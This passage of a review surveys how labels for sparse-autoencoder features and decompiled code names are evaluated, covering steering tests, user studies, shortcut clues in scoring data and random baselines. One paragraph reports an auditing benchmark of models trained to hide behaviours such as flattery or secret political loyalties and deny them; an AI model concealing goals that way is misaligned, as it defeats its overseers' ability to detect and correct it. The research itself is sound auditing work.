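where v is the feature's direction and W_U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. LayerNorm rescales v first. The tokens with the highest and lowest values in w are those the feature promotes and suppresses most directly. The other method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, an explainer turns the list of tokens into a label. Both methods take a hundredth or less of the computation needed to collect activating examples.

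To test a label against the model's outputs, the researchers amplify the labeled feature while the model continues openings such as "I think". They do the same with two random features, and a judge picks which of the three sets of texts fits the label. A random guess would be right a third of the time. The table shows the percentage of labels that passed each test for three groups of SAE features.

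| Label based on | Llama 3.1 8B, input | Llama 3.1 8B, output | GPT-2 (first group), input | GPT-2 (first group), output | GPT-2 (second group), input | GPT-2 (second group), output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56 | 50 | 44 | 44 | 40 | 34 |
| TokenChange | 25 | 53 | 25 | 43 | 6 | 37 |
| Both | 66 | 49 | 59 | 47 | 51 | 40 |

Labels based on TokenChange did much worse on inputs and hardly better on outputs, although the researchers report larger gains on outputs for other models. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence clearly helped with inputs. Some of that gain may come from a weakness in the five-sentence test, since a longer label gives the language model more ideas to try and only one has to work.

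The researchers also compared the two kinds of label for 100 features on which both passed. In 41% of cases the labels were similar. In 23% the output label was a broader version of the input label, and in another 23% each label described a different part of what the feature does. For example, one feature was active in texts about business competition and promoted words about war. The two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" only when read together.

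Puri and colleagues also found a trade-off between input-based and output-based labels. Labels based on the tokens a feature promotes scored higher on faithfulness than labels based on activating examples (0.29 versus 0.21) but lower on clarity (0.38 versus 0.57).

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies the idea to images. The researchers ask a model to describe a blank white picture while they add a feature's direction to the model's activations. Since the picture is blank, whatever the model describes should come from the feature.

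### The intervention score

Paulo and colleagues measure how much easier the label is to guess after reading the altered text. A scorer reads a passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the researchers record the probability it gives to the label as the next words. The score is the average of

log P(label | text with the feature amplified) − log P(label | normal text).

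The test uses 30 prompts per feature. Each prompt ends at the first token that activates the feature, and the model then writes up to eight more tokens.

A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word endlessly, which would be very easy to label. To prevent this, Paulo et al. and Gur-Arieh et al. adjust the intervention's strength until the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without it reaches a set value. FADE does not make this adjustment, which is one reason its faithfulness scores are hard to compare across types of feature.

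The scores were higher for a trained SAE than for a random one, and higher for real labels than for shuffled ones. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which suggests that some features with no simple pattern in their inputs have a simple effect on the output. The researchers used a separate set of labels for each score, so the correlation doesn't mean that a good description of inputs makes a bad description of outputs.

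### Broad labels under intervention

Suppose that amplifying the tight end feature makes 60% of continuations turn to football, but only 10% mention a tight end. "Tight ends" then gets a faithfulness of about 0.10, while "football" and "sport" both get about 0.60. Subtracting R₀ removes the advantage of labels that fit nearly any text, such as "English sentences", but it doesn't lower the score of a label as broad as "sport".

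The three-way choice is also lenient. If a label fits the effects of one random feature in ten, the judge should still pick the right set of texts 90% of the time. The choice would be harder if the alternatives came from features with similar effects, as with the hard negatives for inputs.

In principle, the intervention score handles broad labels better, because a label that was already likely has less room to rise. Suppose the altered text raises the scorer's probability for "sport" from 1% to 10%, and for "football" from 0.1% to 5%. "Football" scores log 50, or 3.9, and "sport" scores log 10, or 2.3. However, the examples in the scorer's instructions pair a passage about the Great Wall of China with the label "Asia", and one containing algebra with "numbers", which could bias the scorer toward broad labels. Comparing real labels with shuffled ones can't show which effect is stronger, because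 that would require deliberately broadened labels.

### Right about inputs, wrong about effects

A label can also be right about a feature's inputs but wrong about its effects. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) has AI agents search for SAE features that represent a given concept. For Portuguese, the agents found several features whose activations tracked the language. Amplifying one of them made the model answer all six test instructions in fluent Portuguese, including requests for a poem and a sum. Amplifying the features that four other agents chose produced no Portuguese. "Portuguese text" reasonably describes the inputs of all these features, but not what those four agents' features do when amplified.

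*ScopeSAE* (2026) compared activations on helpful and harmful answers to find features linked to helpfulness, then amplified those features. This shifted the output in the expected direction only 26% of the time with one standard kind of SAE, and 62.5% of the time with the paper's own design.

Even when the output does change, researchers need to know how often random features would have the same effect. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) amplified features at three strengths while a model answered multiple-choice questions. The effect grew steadily with strength in 51.8% of cases for features that the researchers had selected as promising, and in 46.6% of cases for random active features. A steady increase was therefore weak evidence for a label in this experiment.

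### What running the code can check

Decompilation researchers use a similar test called re-execution. They recompile the decompiled code, run it on test inputs and check whether its results match those of the original program. A match is strong evidence that the code is correct, at least for those inputs, but not that the names are. If a decompiler renamed `get_hash_value` to `delete_user` everywhere, the program would pass the same tests.

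Likewise, changing a feature tests its label only when someone compares the result with the label. That comparison is the weak point of the scores above, because a judge may accept any label that roughly fits.

Researchers could add a similar comparison to re-execution, although this is only a proposal. A language model would read a function's new name, without its code, and write tests the function should pass. From `get_hash_value`, it could infer that the same input should always give the same result and that different inputs should usually give different results. Running the function would show whether it behaves this way. If the same function were wrongly named `delete_user`, it would quickly fail the tests written from that name. A vague name like `process_data` would be harder to catch, because it implies almost nothing that a test could contradict. The score would therefore have to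 count how many useful tests a name leads to, as well as how many the function passes.

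## Whether labels help people do a task

A function named `get_hash_value` could pass every test written from its name, yet the name might save an analyst no time, perhaps because the code already made the function's purpose obvious. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether people find it understandable and convincing) from its utility (whether it helps them achieve a goal). To measure utility, researchers have to give people a task, provide labels to only some of them, and compare the results.

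Most user studies ask people for their opinions rather than measuring how well they do a task. For *ALT4Decompile* (2025), 12 people voted on which version of some decompiled code had the most helpful variable names. *LLEXICORP* (2025) reports that 75% of participants found its summaries of an image model's concepts helpful for understanding a prediction. Neither result shows that the names or summaries improved anyone's understanding.

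### Four decompiled functions

*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 40 people could answer questions about decompiled code. All had some experience of reverse engineering, and 30 were students. Each read four functions of at most 50 lines and answered two questions about each, such as what value a variable would have at a certain line. For each function, the study randomly assigned each participant either the plain output of Hex-Rays, a widely used decompiler, or the same code with variable and type names from DIRTY, a machine-learning tool.

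People differ in skill and questions differ in difficulty, so the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, which includes an adjustment for each person and each question:

log[P/(1 − P)] = β₀ + βD + γ₁C + γ₂R + u + v.

P is the probability of a correct answer. D is 1 for readers who had DIRTY's names and 0 for the others. C and R are the reader's experience of coding and reverse engineering, and u and v adjust for the reader and the question.

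The estimate of β was −0.074, with a standard error of 0.227 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.52 to 0.37. A negative β means that the names lowered the odds of a correct answer, but an estimate this close to zero could easily be due to chance. For a reader who would get 60% of the questions right without the names, the interval corresponds to a score between 47% and 68% with them. The study therefore found no benefit, but it was too small to rule out a useful one.

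In a similar model for time, readers with the names took an estimated 26 seconds longer per question (standard error 17 seconds). The interval runs from 7 seconds faster to 59 seconds slower, so the names are unlikely to save much time.

### Plausible names in the wrong places

Averages don't show what happened on individual questions. One question was about `postorder`, a function that walks through a tree and calls another function at each node. Participants had to match its three arguments to their descriptions.

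| Actual role | Hex-Rays | DIRTY |
|---|---|---|
| The tree | `a1` | `t`, a tree |
| The function to call | `a2`, a function pointer | `e`, of no particular type |
| Extra data to pass along | `a3`, an integer | `cmp`, a comparison function |

DIRTY correctly guessed that the arguments included a tree and a function, but gave the function's name and type to the wrong argument. A later line calls `e`, which reveals the mistake. Almost everyone who saw the plain output answered correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's names answered incorrectly (p = 0.011, the probability of a gap at least this large if the names had no effect). Most of those who answered correctly said they had looked at how the code used each variable. One who answered incorrectly wrote that "the main giveaway is the naming".

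Across all four functions, people who answered wrongly tended to rate DIRTY's types more favorably (p = 0.025), which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign of misplaced trust. They also report a correlation of 0.10 between worse ratings of the types and correct answers, but this is probably the same comparison calculated another way, because the p-values are almost identical. A correlation that small requires about 470 ratings to produce a p-value of 0.025, so the test seems to have treated many ratings from the same person as independent, which makes the result weaker than it looks. The direction is still believable, since readers misled by a name have no reason to rate it badly. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) also cites earlier work in which explanations made people more willing to accept a system's errors.

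Participants' ratings of DIRTY's output were a poor guide to their performance and could be either too high or too low. They strongly preferred its variable names to those of Hex-Rays, by about one point on a five-point scale, but showed no clear preference for its types. On a function that converts numbers to another format, participants with DIRTY's output were faster and more often correct, yet many said its types had hindered them.

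### Similarity scores and performance

Yang and colleagues also checked whether people did better on functions where DIRTY's names were closer to the originals. They measured similarity with several automatic scores and with ratings from 12 expert programmers, whose ratings agreed well (alpha was 0.87). The table gives Spearman correlations for readers who had DIRTY's names. A positive correlation with time means that more similar names went with slower answers.

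| Similarity to the original names | Correlation with time | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.26 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| codeBLEU, which adds code structure | 0.26 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| VarCLR (embedding) | 0.26 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Jaccard (shared n-grams) | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| BERTScore F1 (embedding) | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| Experts' ratings of variable names | 0.26 | −0.12 |
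| Experts' ratings of types | 0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |

By most of these measures, people were slower when the names were more similar to the originals, and by two of them they were also less often correct. The only significant correlation in the expected direction is between BERTScore and correctness. The paper's text says the experts' ratings of types also had a significant negative correlation with correctness, but its table gives the small positive value above.

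Each automatic score has only four values, one per function, so the correlations mainly compare four functions that also differ in difficulty. They don't show that better names make code harder to understand. If DIRTY happened to do best on the hardest function, higher similarity would correlate with slow, wrong answers even if the names helped. BLEU, codeBLEU and VarCLR have identical correlations, evidently because they rank the functions in the same order. Edit distance, which the researchers set aside as unsuitable, gives the opposite result to Jaccard. People were slower and less accurate when the names were further from the originals.

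A better test would measure how much the names improved performance on each of dozens of functions, then compare those improvements with the similarity scores. With four functions, even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24. Yang and colleagues' results neither support nor refute the assumption that similarity predicts usefulness.

The experiment also provides little evidence about function names, because it tested only variable and type names. Both versions of the code printed in the paper keep the original function name, so readers may already have had the best clue. DIRTY was the only tool tested, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. No group saw the programmers' original variable names, so we can't tell whether DIRTY's names were too poor to help or whether even perfect names would have made little difference to these questions.

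### When correct names help

Correct labels improved scores in one experiment. Neumüller, Raschke and Tichy (2025), in *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension*, gave 56 students, academics and professional developers four exercises on the software of a fictional supermarket chain. Half of them saw comments naming the algorithms in the code, such as "Levenshtein Distance", each with a link to Wikipedia. Their median score was 6 points higher than the other half's, an improvement of about 23% (p = 0.040), but they took just as long.

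These labels were specific and always right, because the researchers wrote them. In two exercises, participants had to repair a faulty sorting or search algorithm. Knowing which algorithm the programmer intended may have helped them see where the code departed from it. Some of the benefit may have come from the Wikipedia pages. The result shows that labels can help people understand code, but not that automatic labels are accurate enough to help.

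Even names that programmers choose can mislead. Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, showed nine professional developers six short functions from popular code libraries, with the function names hidden. Some saw the original variable names from the start, while others began with single letters and got the original names in two steps.

For three functions, the original names clearly helped. People who had them took 2 to 7 minutes to understand a function that finds the first match in a text, while those who started with letters instead of names took 12.5 to 22 minutes. For the other three, the names made no significant difference or misled people. One function replaces individual characters, but two of the four people who saw its original names from the start thought that it replaced a whole string. Everyone who started with letters got it right, possibly because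 they had to study the code before any names could suggest an answer.

Another function had a variable called `length`, which made people ask "length of what?", and a misspelled variable, `targetSting`, that held a number rather than a string. Of the people who saw these names from the start, one gave up after 21 minutes and another answered wrongly, while everyone who first saw letters in place of the names eventually succeeded. The groups were tiny, but the researchers had not chosen the functions for their bad names.

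### Reverse engineers with language models

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic task. They asked 24 novices and 24 experts to work out how to obtain a secret file from each of two small programs. For one program, chosen at random, participants could use a language model inside the decompiler to summarize functions, suggest names or look for security flaws. The researchers scored each written solution from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the time taken.

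With a language model, novices' rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, about the same as experts'. Elsewhere, the paper gives novices' unaided rate as 0.06, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Experts did not improve significantly. The novices' gain can't be attributed to function names alone, since participants asked for summaries nearly twice as often as for names.

The results for names alone are less encouraging. People who wrote more names, types and comments themselves tended to understand more, but understanding did not correlate with the number the language model wrote. The researchers suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to an idea of what the code does, and that this benefit is lost when a model supplies the name. Another explanation is that people who already understand a program find it easier to name its parts. Understanding was also higher among people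 who more often read a model's summary and then renamed the function themselves, which fits both explanations.

The quality of the names depended on the function. For 13 functions that implement well-known algorithms, the language models' names were correct 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people's names. For 37 other functions, the figures were 57% and 65%, and the difference was not significant. (The paper calls the first difference significant but prints p = 0.4, presumably a misprint.)

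Three participants reported a buffer overflow, a common type of security flaw, that did not exist, after the language model suggested it to each of them in a different function. They spent at least 231% more time than average on those functions. Many experts still rated the language-model features as useful, even though they did no better with them.

The reader of a label may be a language model. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave the same two programs to nine models working as independent agents. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 came within one point of the best human group on both. Richer versions of the code, including the original source, substantially improved the results of models with public weights but had no detectable effect on the results of the leading closed models. Each model had only five runs per program and condition, and the strongest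 may have had little room to improve. The agents read less code when it was richer, so names and other clues may still save effort.

Misleading names also pushed models towards wrong descriptions of code in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026). Changing a function's name misled them more than changing the name of a parameter or local variable, even though the function name appeared only 1.11 times on average. If people respond in the same way, Yang and colleagues' experiment may understate how much function names can help and how much they can harm.

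### Experts' labels for features

No comparable experiment exists for feature labels. The closest is a comparison of scores that Parkhamchuk and Payne described on the forum LessWrong in 2026. Interpretability experts labelled 27 SAE features using Neuronpedia, where they could test their own prompts and amplify each feature. A language-model agent with similar tools labelled the same features, as did Delphi, EleutherAI's standard labelling software.

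| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts' labels had the highest average score for only one feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne still consider them better, because they cover weak activations, the limits of the pattern and effects on the output. They argue that the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, handles these qualifications poorly.

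For one feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which also included "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Any text that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's, so a careful reader would find at least as many of the active texts with the expert's label. The expert's label could lose points only on inactive texts that contain the two extra phrases, and such texts should be rare in a random sample. So most of the 38-point gap must come from the scorer failing to apply the label.

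For another feature, the expert wrote that it predicts a next word related to applications. This label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Detection can't test such a claim about the model's output.

Other cases are less clear. A label about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways scored 30.5%, well below chance. Parkhamchuk and Payne say it was accurate when they tested it by hand, but a person might also struggle to apply it to new texts. The narrow gap on the embedding score suggests that the experts at least identified the right topics.

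The researchers see the results as weak evidence that many SAE features are too messy for any short label to score well. Such a ceiling may explain why the agent failed to beat Delphi, but not why the experts scored so much lower than both. The ceiling for "so far" was at least 97.5%.

The results are stronger evidence against the score than against the experts, but they don't show that the experts' labels are more useful. The researchers chose the criteria for a good label themselves, and nobody had to use the labels for a task. A direct test would give each set of labels to people who had not seen the features and ask them to predict which texts activate each feature. If they did better with the experts' labels, the scorer would be at fault.

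### Using features to investigate a model

Studies of people using features for practical tasks rarely isolate the effect of the labels. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants had 30 minutes to find features linked to a news classifier's "Sports" predictions and to its errors. The tool's main table showed statistics and an example text for each feature instead of a written label.

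In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people worked with models that first predict a set of labeled concepts and then base their answers on them. Participants could correct a concept and see what changed. They made fewer corrections over time, which the researchers take as a sign that they were learning how the model behaved. But researchers choose such concepts in advance and train the model to predict them, so their labels are more reliable than those added to an SAE afterwards.

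One reason for the lack of studies is the time they take. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took 25 minutes on average to explain and assess just two features of an image model. After the researchers removed vague and missing answers, 16 of the 21 participants remained.

Language-model agents are cheaper to test than people. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and not to admit to them. An agent then tried to find each model's behaviour by questioning it, with or without an extra tool. With questions alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. A tool that showed the agent the most active SAE features helped little on any type of model.

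The researchers found that tools could reveal useful evidence in separate tests and still not help the agent, which sometimes ignored the evidence, lost it among irrelevant results or failed to draw the right conclusion. An agent can fail to benefit from a correct label for the same reasons. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of label quality, because better labels would not help if the SAE had no feature for the hidden behaviour.

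### The price of being specific

In *Exploring Code Comprehension in Scientific Programming* (2025), a survey of research scientists, generic names and inaccurate names each came up as problems 29 times. But their effects differ, since a specific wrong name can leave an analyst worse off than no name at all.

Suppose that a correct specific name saves an analyst s minutes, a wrong one costs c minutes, and a vague one makes no difference. If the specific name has a probability p of being right, it is better than the vague one on average when ps > (1 − p)c, or

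p > c/(s + c).

If a correct name saves two minutes and a wrong one wastes six, more than 75% of names must be correct for them to save time overall. In Basque and colleagues' study, the language models' names were 85% accurate for well-known algorithms and 57% accurate for other functions, so with these invented figures, only the names for well-known algorithms would be worth using. Shang and colleagues' rating scale sets the threshold at 50%, which is high enough only if a wrong name wastes no more time than a correct one saves.

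If readers spend half a minute checking each name against the code and catch every wrong one, they save an average of 2p − 0.5 minutes, which is positive whenever p is above 25%. The readers who looked at how `postorder` used its arguments were making a similar check. A tool could encourage such checks by showing the line of code that best supports each name.

The natural way to check a feature's label is to read a few texts that activate the feature. This would quickly show that "quarterbacks" is the wrong label for the tight end feature, but it wouldn't rule out "sport", which fits all of the texts. "Sport" can do more harm than `process_data`, which is at least true of the function. If someone switched off the feature to stop a model from discussing sport, the model would still discuss every part of the subject except tight ends.

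## Scores that can be earned without reading the label

With no correct label to compare against, a score needs a control, which is the result of the same test when the scorer doesn't read the label. A balanced accuracy of 0.84 on a fuzzing test is well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, but 0.5 is the right control only if the test items themselves contain no clue to the answers. If they do, a scorer that follows that clue could give 0.84 to "tight ends", to "sport" and to a label about tax law.

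Chen looked in public test data for clues that could earn a good score without the label. Chen calls a rule explanation-free if it depends only on how researchers built the test items. The rule can use a token's position, which tokens are marked, and which text a token belongs to, but not the label or the words of the text. When such a rule does as well as a language model, the model's score alone is not evidence about the label.

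### Counting the marks

Neuronpedia stores the answers that language models gave in its fuzzing tests. Chen took 1,001 of these runs, which cover 500 random GPT-2 features. A run usually has 20 active texts and five inactive ones, and the software marks the two kinds differently:

- In an active text, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text.
- In an inactive text, it marks n random tokens, where n is the average number of active tokens in the active texts, rounded up.

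The number n includes weakly active tokens that stay unmarked in the active texts, so inactive texts tend to have more marks (3.6 on average, against 1.9). Suppose the tight end feature always has an activation of 2 on "tight" and 8 on "end". The threshold is 2.4, so the software marks only "end". But two tokens are active, so n is 2. These are two invented items from such a test:

| Text | Marked tokens | Number of marks | Correct answer |
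|---|---|---|---|
| The Patriots' tight end caught it | end | 1 | Active |
| You can deduct office rent | can, rent | 2 | Inactive |

In one run for GPT-2 feature 24047, every active text had one mark and every inactive text had two. Anyone who noticed this could get all 25 items right by counting marks, without knowing what the feature responds to.

Chen's count rule classifies a text as active unless it has exactly n marks. Its average balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. The rule has an unfair advantage because it uses n, which comes from the activations. A second rule, which doesn't use n, classifies a text as active if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run. It scored 0.905. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models.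 On 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, the second rule's lead was small enough to be due to chance.

The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with a version of the scoring software. That version reproduced the stored order of the texts in all 2,030 runs Chen checked, which is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are right.

There is a simple limit on what counting can achieve. If pₖ is the share of active texts with k marks and qₖ is the share of inactive texts with k marks, the best possible balanced accuracy is

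½(1 + D), where D = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|.

For feature 24047, D and the limit are both 1. If 80% of the active texts had one mark and all the other texts had two, D would be 0.8 and the limit 0.9. If active and inactive texts had the same distribution of marks, D would be 0, and counting would be no better than guessing.

### Position and order

Neuronpedia's GPT-2 excerpts are 17 tokens long, and the software centres them on the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of the active excerpts. A simulator that predicted 1 for the ninth token of every excerpt and 0 for the rest would get an average correlation of 0.732.

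Chen derives this kind of score from a formula that doesn't involve the label. If only ninth tokens are ever active, the correlation is

r = √[(1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²)],

where π is the share of tokens that are in ninth place (1/17) and κ is the standard deviation of the ninth tokens' activations divided by their mean. With 20 equally strong active excerpts and five inactive ones, κ is 0.5 and r is 0.89. Real features get less because their peaks vary in strength and neighbouring tokens are often active too.

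A scorer can also get most fuzzing answers right from the positions of the marks alone. Treating a text as active if its ninth token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Newer versions of Delphi don't centre the excerpts by default, but they mark one fixed position in every inactive text. Only 4.3% of active texts have a mark there, so treating a text as inactive if that position is marked gives 0.978.

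The simulation data that OpenAI published for GPT-2 XL has a different clue, the order of the texts. Each neuron's file lists the five most strongly activating texts before the random ones. Predicting 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for every other token gives an average correlation of 0.227 on Chen's sample of 400 neurons. That is higher than the 0.160 of GPT-4's simulator and about 79% of the 0.288 that knowing each text's average activation would give.

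GPT-4 never saw the order of the files, so it can't have used this clue. But a simulator can earn similar credit by recognising the right kind of text, so it helps to split the correlation into the parts earned within texts and between them. Chen used this split to compare GPT-4's simulator with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. With the same labels, Jev's average correlation was 0.037 higher, but 0.027 of that came from the part between texts. Most of Jev's lead therefore came from picking out the right texts, which is a real improvement but a lesser one than finding the right tokens within them.

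### Did the language models use the clues?

To test whether scorers were following the clue, Chen gave each inactive text the marks of an active text of the same length and ran the fuzzing test again. The count rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, and the ninth-token rule's from 0.979 to 0.494. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, which had produced half of the stored runs, changed by only −0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.005 to 0.003), so Llama had evidently not been counting marks.

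The evidence is less reassuring for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced nearly all the other runs. It accepted active texts 24 percentage points less often when their ninth token was unmarked. Such texts may be harder, but Llama accepted them only 4 points less often, which could be due to chance. Google had retired the Gemini model by then, so Chen could not run it on the corrected items.

The study also does not show that published rankings are wrong. For 49 features, Jev's simulation scores on the stored excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on excerpts that Chen cut at random positions. The average score fell from 0.48 to 0.33, but a follow-up experiment indicated that this was because the new excerpts were longer, not because they lacked the position clue. Chen also compared two SAEs of different sizes for Gemma 2 9B, and removing the clue from the marks changed the gap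 between their fuzzing scores by only 0.004.

This is only slightly reassuring. Llama didn't reproduce the published gap between the two SAEs, with or without the clue. Chen also tried to check the ranking test by planting a position clue in the data, but the planted clue raised the scores without reordering the features much. We therefore don't know whether the test would detect a real reordering.

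Clues like these become a bigger problem when researchers train a scorer on the data. Chen trained a small network on the stored excerpts to predict which tokens were active. It scored 0.526 on new features, while the same network trained without any labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much.

### Shuffled labels

A more direct control is to give each feature another feature's label and score it again. If the score hardly changes, the scorer isn't using the label. Chen ran this control for 49 features on new 64-token excerpts in which the strongest activation could be anywhere. Predicting the centre token scored only 0.003 on these excerpts. The table gives average correlations in simulation.

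| Scorer | Test data | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | New excerpts, 49 features | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | New excerpts, 49 features | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Jev | OpenAI's data, 400 neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 |

In all three rows, nearly the whole score depends on having the right label. On the new excerpts, 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from within texts, so Jev was mostly finding the right tokens. Jev's maker has not disclosed its design or training data. Chen offers the result to show that a scorer can pass, not to recommend Jev.

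Shuffling labels can understate how much of a score is available without a label. Chen's small network kept only 31% of its score, about 0.16, when its labels were shuffled, but the version trained without labels reached 0.438. A wrong label misleads a scorer that has learned to use labels, so the scorer does worse than it would with no label.

Chen therefore counts a score as evidence about a label only if the real label scores higher than the best rule that ignores the label, tested on the same items, and a shuffled label does not. The first condition rules out Llama's stored fuzzing scores because the count rule does better, even though Llama apparently wasn't counting. That condition is sensible for a new benchmark, where researchers can remove the clues, but it would discard some older scores that probably do reflect the labels.

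Passing both conditions doesn't show that a label is precise, since even "sport" would easily beat a shuffled label on the tight end feature.

The same control could help with function names. A researcher could swap names between functions in a program and ask a language-model judge to rate them again. `get_hash_value` should get a much lower rating on a function that prints a banner, while `process_data` might keep most of its original rating. A small drop in rating would suggest that the name is vague or the judge is too lenient.

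### Chen's four checks

Chen recommends that benchmarks do the following:

1. Report the best explanation-free rule beside every score.
2. Cut excerpts at random positions, and include the special marker that opens a text when computing activations.
3. Draw the marks for inactive texts from the same distribution as those for active texts.
4. Report the within-text part of every simulation score.

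The opening marker changes the activations drastically. When Chen recomputed activations for the stored excerpts, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's was 0.98 with the marker and 0.08 without it.

The second and third checks remove known clues with almost no work. The first is harder to complete because there may be a better rule that no one has thought of. Chen found several of the rules only after looking at the data.

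### Random models

A label can be accurate for a feature that has nothing to do with what the model learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Version | What the researchers changed |
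|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized | They replaced all the weights with random numbers that have the same mean and variance |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | As above, but they kept the learned vectors for tokens |
| Step 0 | They used the model's initial weights, from before training |
| Control | They gave each token in the trained model a new random vector every time it occurred |

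Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features sampled from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions did worse relative to the trained version in the smallest model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

The likely explanation is that a random model still gives the same token the same starting vector each time, so an SAE can find features for individual words. One feature of a random model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". "The word 'Stark'" would be an accurate label and should score highly, but the explainer's label was about individuals or entities with authority over something. In the control, tokens have no consistent vectors, so a label has little to describe.

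These results are a reason not to treat high label scores as proof that an SAE has found learned concepts. They don't show that fuzzing scores labels incorrectly, or that scorers ignore the label, the problem Chen tested for.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained models from random ones. They calculated how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

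H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation on token i. H is 0 if the feature is active on only one token. In trained models, the average entropy rises in later layers, while in random models it tends to stay low. Entropy isn't enough by itself, because the meaningless features of the control also have high entropy. The trained model was the only version with features that had both high entropy and high fuzzing scores. One of these was active on parts of surnames, such as the beginning of "Dunham". It had a fuzzing score of 0.90.

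### Random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and made parts of the SAE random instead. They built three kinds of baseline:

- Frozen decoder: the feature directions are random and never change, but the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, learns normally.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
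- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what each feature responds to, and training sets only the activation threshold and the decoder.

GPT-4o mini labelled 200 random features from each SAE. It then used each label to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature. Half of the texts did. The similar averages mentioned earlier, 0.90 and 0.87, are for a fully trained SAE and its soft-frozen counterpart.

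The soft-frozen SAE is only partly random, because training can still change its directions. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can also reach a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, with any direction at right angles to that point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions almost never have a cosine above 0.1, so training can move a direction far enough to make it useful. The encoder also trains without this constraint, and a label for a feature's inputs describes what the encoder does.

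The frozen encoder is therefore the better baseline for labels. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, a much smaller share than for a trained SAE. That is still enough to be a warning, since a label can score 0.7 on a feature whose response is essentially random.

In 30 comparisons with random baselines, trained SAEs were also significantly better at isolating known concepts in single features 21 times, and at making targeted changes to the model's answers 20 times. The label scores can't be tested for significance in the same way because they come from a single training run per SAE. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE, using several runs where possible, and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

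A test can reject random features and still accept features that don't do what their descriptions suggest. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) linked each SAE feature to the next token that was most overrepresented where the feature was active. A feature passed if that token was more than four times as common there as elsewhere. The test rejected all 16 artificial features, which included random directions and scrambled copies of real features.

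The researchers then removed real features that had passed, one at a time, and measured how well the model still predicted the linked token. Removal hurt predictions of that token significantly more than other predictions for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar levels of activity. The links were clearly informative, but more than half lacked this further support. Some of these may be wrong, and others may reflect effects too small for the experiment to detect.

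### Finding the intruder

A label may score badly because of a fault in the label or in the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, separate the two with a test that uses no label. A reader sees five 32-token excerpts. Four activate the feature and have their active tokens marked. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features instead and has random tokens marked. The reader has to find the intruder, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

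The two researchers took the test themselves for 105 features of a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the other four excerpts came from the feature's strongest activations. Their accuracy was over 80% for a third of the features and under 30% for one in seven.

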